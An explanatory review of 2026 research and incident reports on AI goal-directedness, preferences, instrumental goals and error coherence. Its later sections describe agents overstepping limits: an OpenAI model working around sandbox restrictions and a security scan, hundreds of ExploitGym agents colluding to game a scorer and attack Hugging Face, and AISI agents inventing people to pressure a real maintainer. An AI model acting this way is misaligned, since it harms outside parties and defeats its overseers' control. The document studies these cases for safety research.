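A model's ranking can affect the world only if it affects what the model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first repeated the choice experiment with seven more recent models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices, so the models' rankings were quite consistent.

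The researchers then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical incidents, and to translate from Chinese. They told each model that if its work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. The outcome came from the top third of the model's ranking in one version and the bottom third in the other. A panel of other language models compared the two pieces of work without knowing which outcome each was tied to.

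| Comparison | How often the panel preferred the first |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Plea for special effort against no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator against "skilled" one | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The result for high-ranked outcomes was indistinguishable from chance, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. The plea for effort showed that the models could do better work and that the panel could recognise it, which rules out the simplest alternative explanations. So these models ranked outcomes consistently but didn't work harder to bring about the ones they ranked highly.

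Models did worse work, however, when success would fund something harmful, so the consequences described in a prompt can affect output. The researchers chose causes that safety training probably discourages, so the models may have been reacting to an objectionable request without weighing its results. Zhou and Ackerman also cite work by Slama and colleagues in which models' donation advice and refusals followed the models' preferences, but effects on task performance were mixed or absent.

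A model's preferences seem more likely to influence its choices between outcomes than the quality of work that leads to an outcome indirectly. This may explain why *Utility Engineering* found models acting on their utilities when asked which painting to save. The difference is only partly comforting for someone relying on narrow outputs, because recommendations are a common narrow output and these preferences appear in them.

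### How fully models pursue an assigned goal

A model might lack ends of its own and still pursue its user's goal relentlessly. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how fully a model uses its abilities to achieve a goal it has been given. Their score is

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of ability − random result).

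For example, suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks. On average, choosing at random gives 15 cm, the model gets 16.5 cm, and full use of its skills would give 17 cm. The score is (16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.75. MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness does not correct for ability, so an agent with weak skills scores low even when it uses them fully.

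The researchers measured the models' capabilities by testing them on the parts of each task separately. One part was estimating a block's height from noisy measurements, with no limit on how many a model could take. All eight models took fewer measurements when the estimate was a step in building a tower than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor tower without taking them.

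Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities, but most models fell short on at least some tasks. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped only a little. The models kept roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests the score measures a fairly general trait. This trait differs from skill. For instance, GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a specified arrangement but did no better than other models when it also had to choose the arrangement.

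The test covered models from early 2025 in a single toy environment. The researchers also tried reasoning models but left them out because they often invented the environment's responses. A low score could also result from competing aims, since developers may have trained the models to keep answers short or finish promptly. The test therefore shows that the models pursued the assigned goal incompletely, but not whether they were pursuing anything else.

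*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports a similar mixture of persistence and distraction. The agent tested coped well with instrumental goals and with changes to its environment that didn't make the task harder, but it was sensitive to difficulty and to irrelevant cues that looked like goals.

### Instrumental goals during training

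There is a theoretical reason to expect instrumental goals to become more common when training rewards results. *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) examines this question and introduces InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 test scenarios covering behaviour such as evading shutdown, making copies of oneself and deceiving people. A language model judges whether each response shows such behaviour.

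Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, used these scenarios to follow the open OLMo-3 models through training. The models learned first from example answers, then from pairs of better and worse answers (preference training), and finally from reinforcement on problems whose answers a program can check.

| Stage of training | Instrumental responses, 7 billion parameters | Instrumental responses, 32 billion parameters |
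|---|---|---|
| After example answers | 25.0% | 35.5% |
| After preference training | 38.2% | not tested |
| Reinforcement, step 200 | 46.1% | not tested |
| Reinforcement, step 800 | 22.4% | not tested |
| End of reinforcement | 11.8% | 22.4% |

Models in this family gave more instrumental responses after preference training and fewer after the full course of reinforcement learning. The rise early in reinforcement learning is weak evidence, because it was only six of the 76 scenarios and step 200 had the highest count of 13 intermediate snapshots. The later fall was much larger, from 35 scenarios to nine.

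The fall makes sense because planning to avoid shutdown doesn't help a model solve an algebra problem. The result provides little evidence about agents trained on long projects where extra computing power or access would help, which are the systems for which the theory predicts trouble.

The figures also depend on the language model that judged the responses. A second judge model agreed with it on 88% of responses at the end of training, but on only 55% at step 200. The researchers cut off every response at 1,024 tokens, which might also have affected the figures if training taught the model to reason for longer before answering. A response that describes evading shutdown also isn't an actual attempt to do so. Alparslan and colleagues warn that a lower rate might mean less instrumental reasoning or merely less expression of it.

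### Measuring whether mistakes are consistent

When a model does something people didn't intend, it may be pursuing the wrong goal or acting incoherently. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the proportion of each. Their study, which came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, is the main empirical case against expecting AI to fail by coherently pursuing an unintended goal.

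They give a model the same task many times and divide its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the correct one, and variance is how much its results differ from one attempt to another. The study defines incoherence as variance divided by total error. Suppose two models each write a program many times, and each fails 20% of the ten tests that check it. Model A always fails the same two tests. Model B has a 20% chance of failing each test on every attempt. Scoring a pass as 1 and a failure as 0 gives

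| Model | Error | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0% |
| B | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 80% |

Model B averages 0.8 on each test, 0.2 below a perfect score, and 0.2 squared is 0.04. Both models are wrong equally often, but only A's mistakes follow a pattern that could reflect a consistent aim. The pattern could just as easily reflect a gap in A's knowledge.

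#### Results by reasoning length and model size

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The tasks included science and general knowledge questions, fixes to real software, and questions about topics such as the model's own survival. On all of them, models were more incoherent on questions that led them to reason longer or take more actions. When asked about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 gave a different response on almost every attempt.

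Harder questions tend to require more reasoning, so the researchers checked whether difficulty explained this pattern by comparing attempts at the same question. Attempts with more reasoning than the model's median for that question were substantially more incoherent but about as accurate as the shorter ones. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, however, incoherence fell slightly for all except Sonnet 4, so long reasoning may be a sign that a model has become confused rather than a cause of incoherence.

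As Qwen3 models grew, their errors became less incoherent on easy questions, but incoherence stayed level or rose on the hardest ones. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance. The researchers interpret this as the networks learning the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably.

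Averaging several answers reduced variance, as statistical theory predicts. This is practical for exam questions but often not for agents, which can't take back an email or restore a deleted file to average over several attempts.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. They make an exception for badly chosen training objectives. A more capable model may achieve such an objective more reliably, and its remaining errors will be mostly bias. Højmark and colleagues studied o3 snapshots that increasingly followed their grader, and these suggest that the exception is a real possibility.

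#### Criticism and the reply

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that this technical definition has little to do with the ordinary meaning of incoherence. A model that makes almost no errors can still count as highly incoherent if variance accounts for most of the error that remains. In the programming example, a model with a 1% chance of failing each test would score 99% for incoherence, though most people would call it very reliable. A broken model that gives the same wrong answer to everything would score zero.

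The post also argues that the paper emphasises the results on model size that suit its thesis. In the Gemma 3 family, for instance, incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions. The small networks trained to imitate an optimiser were biased because they lacked ability, so their bias isn't evidence about models that can do what people want but are inclined to do something else.

One commenter pointed out that varying one's behaviour is sometimes the best strategy, as in rock, paper, scissors. This doesn't affect exam questions with one correct answer, but it makes the measure harder to extend to competitive situations. Another commenter thought the result for difficult tasks was trivial because harder tasks produce more mistakes, but more mistakes don't necessarily mean more incoherence. If Model B's chance of failing each test rises from 20% to 50%, its incoherence falls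 from 80% to 50%. The finding about long reasoning therefore needs some explanation beyond a higher failure rate.

In an exchange about what the study can reveal about hidden goals, one commenter argued that a highly capable system with the wrong objective should fail in consistent ways, so inconsistent failures are some evidence against such systems. The post's author replied that a deceptive system would behave well while people were measuring it, so the data would include its honest mistakes but not its deliberate failures. The author seems to be right about systems that can recognise a test, though the commenter's argument still has some force for systems that can't.

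In the comments, one of the study's authors conceded part of the criticism, saying that "coherence" had caused confusion, that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise, and that some of the writing had overstated the implications, especially for superintelligence. Hägele and colleagues then revised their blog post to describe the relationship between intelligence and incoherence in errors as inconsistent, and to call the result for long tasks their most robust finding. They also acknowledge there that their method needs a well-defined correct result, which limits what they can conclude about open-ended or hidden goals. They still consider the results some evidence that future failures may resemble industrial accidents.

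### What present models can show about stronger ones

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the broader claim in January 2026 that the models people have observed depart from the theoretical picture of an AI that pursues a single goal in a "clean, consequentialist manner". The tests support this claim for the models they cover. Those models often used less than their full ability on an assigned goal, didn't work harder for outcomes they ranked highly, and made less consistent mistakes on longer tasks.

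The usual answer is that the behavior of weak systems is little evidence of how strong ones will behave. A commenter on the LessWrong post argued that the case for expecting coherence rests on its connection to the ability to plan, carry out plans and adapt them, and never depended on how any existing system behaves. Amodei has described the AI he expects as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and the commenter replied that such a country would have to be good at pursuing complex, long-term goals to get anything useful done. Developers are also deliberately training for this ability.

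This answer is persuasive about competence, as Soares's argument was. But it repeats the inference Christiano questioned, that a system able to pursue a goal for a long time will have a goal that users can't change. The results from *Utility Engineering* and from Zhou and Ackerman are relevant to that inference because they concern what models prefer when nobody has told them what to want. If stronger models began to work harder for the outcomes they ranked highly, that would be a significant warning, and researchers could check for it by repeating the same experiment.

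Tests can also require more consistency than an agent needs to do harm. *The Hot Mess of AI* compares separate attempts at a task, and the author who replied to critics acknowledged that the study didn't examine whether errors within a single attempt are related. An agent might pursue one unintended aim in one attempt and an unrelated one in the next. Its errors would have high variance, and no utility function would describe it well. But if it could work for hours with access to other people's computers, one determined attempt would be enough to take it far outside its task.

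## Agents that went beyond their assigned task in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed or discovered several cases in which agents given a bounded task had acted on other people's systems. Most of these agents were taking tests of hacking ability with some safeguards switched off, so the cases are weak evidence about ordinary use. They are still valuable evidence about motives, because investigators could compare the agents' actions and written reasoning.

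### A result posted in public

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the simplest case. OpenAI had a model designed to work alone for very long periods attempt a public challenge to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but it followed the challenge's instructions, which tell participants to submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Restrictions on its test environment blocked the submission, which is where earlier models had given up, but this model spent an hour finding a way around them.

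Conflicting instructions explain why the model tried to post on GitHub, but not why it kept trying after being blocked. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training one to remember them kept it aligned for longer. The model may therefore have kept trying partly because it forgot an instruction, which would not require a hidden goal.

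OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. One of the six came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same challenge.

On a different problem, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions and deliberately got past a security scan that had stopped its first attempt. OpenAI concluded that each step in a long run can look acceptable even when the steps together lead to an outcome nobody would approve. OpenAI paused internal use of the model, added a monitor that reviews the whole run, and then restored limited access.

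### The attack on Hugging Face

The main case began on 8 July, when OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on the ExploitGym benchmark. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified vulnerability and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, to prove it had succeeded. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on its production servers and copied private material.

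METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what led to this. METR, which evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members and a Redwood Research contractor to OpenAI for six days. They found that events unfolded roughly as follows:

1. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to solve through the specified vulnerability, and started looking for ways to cheat.
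2. Within hours of starting to exchange messages, they worked out how to produce the correct flags without breaking into anything.
3. They had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and believed that a scorer would read the record of their actions and reject flags obtained this way.
4. Hundreds of agents then worked together on ways to fool the scorer, and attacked Hugging Face in search of information about how it worked.

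The belief in the third step was false. According to METR, OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

#### What the agents were looking for

METR used AI agents to classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour with the most new participants. An agent could have more than one reason.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
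|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

In METR's account, about 60% of these agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer, and about 30% were mainly looking for solutions or other agents' records. In July, Fortune (2026) had instead described the agents as looking for answers that would let them pass the test, and OpenAI's technical report still emphasised this a month later. METR's account better fits the fact that many agents were already confident that their task had no legitimate solution. But METR cautions that the two motives were often hard to tell apart, and that it didn't have time to check the classifications in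 detail.

The theory of instrumental goals would predict the third row, since credentials and computing infrastructure help with almost any plan. Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them, but hoped to find something useful and share it.

The agents also recognised that the attack was outside their task, which ExploitGym's instructions clearly limited to the specified vulnerability. One acknowledged this, then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few agents showed restraint, including one that refused to take part and another that vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to a dataset.

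#### What training had rewarded

The second main source, a technical report that OpenAI published on the same day as METR's, describes how training had rewarded similar behaviour. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test only from outside. The agent gained access to the original, copied it and received a reward. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular update time, although the site offered no way to set one. The agent obtained administrator access, changed the time and was also rewarded. This kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs that contributed to the research model behind most of the attack.

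Broken training tasks are a likely reason agents went beyond their assigned task. When a task has no legitimate solution, an agent can score only by going out of bounds. Suppose that 5% of training tasks are broken, and that going out of bounds solves one in ten of those. A model that always stays in bounds loses only half a percentage point of its average score. But every success on a broken task comes from going out of bounds, so training can reinforce nothing else on those tasks. Training therefore selects for a side effect that raises the score, much as a model learned targeted manipulation even though only a small minority of users were susceptible to it.

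The same pattern appeared during the test. The 198 ExploitGym tasks that no model had ever solved made up 22% of the 898 tasks, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that a model had solved before. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join the discussion.

Agents had been leaving each other notes since May, when one of them asked for a file it needed for a training task. OpenAI thinks this grew out of training with an official tool for collaboration. Its review found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant in one training run, while more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't supposed to, rose sharply.

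### AISI's 122 runs

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a smaller case with much better figures. In 122 runs, AISI had seven models attempt a security challenge on simulated networks. It gave them internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In 10 runs (8%), agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

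| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the actions were part of one agent's sustained attempt to insert malicious code into a public software project. The agent invented several people and used them to press a real maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. The runs were also not fully independent, because one agent left public messages and instructions that later agents found and used.

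AISI concluded that the agents were trying to complete the challenge, and that deception was a by-product of their persistence. In some runs, a badly configured prompt made the agent believe that no solution existed within the rules. AISI had also not told the agents to avoid contacting or deceiving people online, because it hadn't been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. But some agents went beyond the limits of the challenge even when they had everything they needed to solve it properly.

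It is also unclear what the agents believed about their surroundings. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* describes an agent that thought GitHub was probably real but apparently decided that the developers on it were part of the exercise. If so, it misjudged who would be affected by its actions, which is a different failure from not caring about the consequences.

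### Whether newer models stay in bounds more often

In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain more often than previous OpenAI models. These attacks took place entirely in simulation.

Yet OpenAI describes Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Its evidence includes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that Astra's behaviour in the simulation triggered about half as many flags for more serious misalignment as Sol's.

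Both results could be true. Most ordinary coding tasks probably offer little reason to attack anyone, whereas AISI was looking specifically for attacks. The rate of completed attacks also depends on skill, not just willingness. If two models each attempt an attack in 30% of runs, but one succeeds in 90% of its attempts and the other in 20%, they complete attacks in 27% and 6% of runs despite being equally willing. The harm depends on the rate of completed attacks, but a developer would also want to know how often each model tried.

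### Weighing the explanations

The explanations overlap, but each predicts something that an experimenter could check.

| Explanation | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|
| Pursuit of the score | Agents stay in bounds once they learn that the scorer gives full marks for reporting an impossible task |
| Habits selected in training | Agents keep probing despite this information, mostly in ways that training had rewarded |
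| Imitation of human experts | The same model behaves much the same way before reinforcement learning |
| Unclear instructions | An explicit prohibition stops the behaviour |
| Misconfigured tests | Agents stay in bounds whenever the task has a permitted solution |

Unclear instructions cannot explain the Hugging Face attack, since the agents discussed the rule at length while trying to get around it. Unclear instructions may have contributed more to the AISI case. Wording can matter even in ordinary work. When Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for security risks, told agents that their task was urgent, some turned to hacking after meeting obstacles such as "access denied" errors.

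Misconfigured tests better explain when agents looked for another route than why they took it. An agent that treated the rules as part of the task would have reported that the task was impossible. AISI's agents sometimes went out of scope even when a permitted solution was available.

The agents probably learned some of their methods by imitation, because accounts of real attacks describe people hunting for leaked passwords and inventing identities. But professional security testers normally work within an agreed scope and report serious problems. By contrast, among roughly 1,300 transcripts, METR found only three to six in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which an agent did so. Imitation also doesn't explain why probing increased during reinforcement learning.

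The agents' mistake about the scorer is the strongest evidence that they explicitly pursued the score. They spent days trying to satisfy a check that OpenAI had not set up, and warned newcomers not to look at the flags in case this disqualified them. These actions made sense only given what the agents predicted the scorer would do. One agent abandoned an experiment on the scorer after estimating that the experiment had perhaps a 20% chance of ruining the agent's own task and would help in fewer than 5% of cases. If the written reasoning reflects how the agents made their decisions, this is consequentialist reasoning in the full sense.

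But an agent that cared only about its own score would have had little reason to help the others so readily. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail, so that others could learn from the result. Many of them believed that the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they expected to lose little by helping. At least one agent, though, agreed to give up a very large remaining budget. Habits of cooperation from training seem to explain this better than a desire for a high score.

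The most plausible account combines selection with explicit planning. Training rewarded agents for getting past obstacles by any route that worked, which produced agents that could work out new routes themselves. To find out how much each contributed, researchers could change what agents believe about the scorer while keeping the developers' rules the same, as Højmark and colleagues did in their experiments on reward-seeking. They could also retrain a model without the broken tasks. Most of the behaviour should then disappear if it consists mainly of specific habits, but a model that had learned to pursue scores in general would still look for new ways to cheat. According to The Decoder, METR has called for investigations of this kind, including into whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs. METR's own investigation of the Hugging Face attack did not cover training,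 so the account of what training rewarded comes only from OpenAI.

### Why the incidents give no overall rate

The share of agents that joined the Hugging Face attack depends on which agents are counted. It was about 1 in 30 if OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, and about 1 in 130 if it launched 90,000. But of the 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined. Their decisions were not independent, because the agents were reading each other's messages and assigning each other work, and a single discovery led hundreds of them to join.

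OpenAI later built a test of how often models compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the models ran with ChatGPT's normal software and system prompt. Tests without these protections are therefore a poor guide to how often incidents happen among customers. They may be a better guide to the risk inside AI companies, where researchers sometimes run their most capable models with fewer restrictions.

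Disclosed cases are the ones that somebody noticed and chose to publish. AISI discovered its incident because a security monitor picked up unusual traffic, and it then began checking past evaluations for behaviour it might have missed. METR's transcripts came from searches for signs of the attack or of the agents' messages, so they can't show how often other agents went beyond their task without leaving those signs. To estimate an overall rate, developers would have to review a random sample of all their agents' runs, including those that triggered no alert, and report how many they reviewed.
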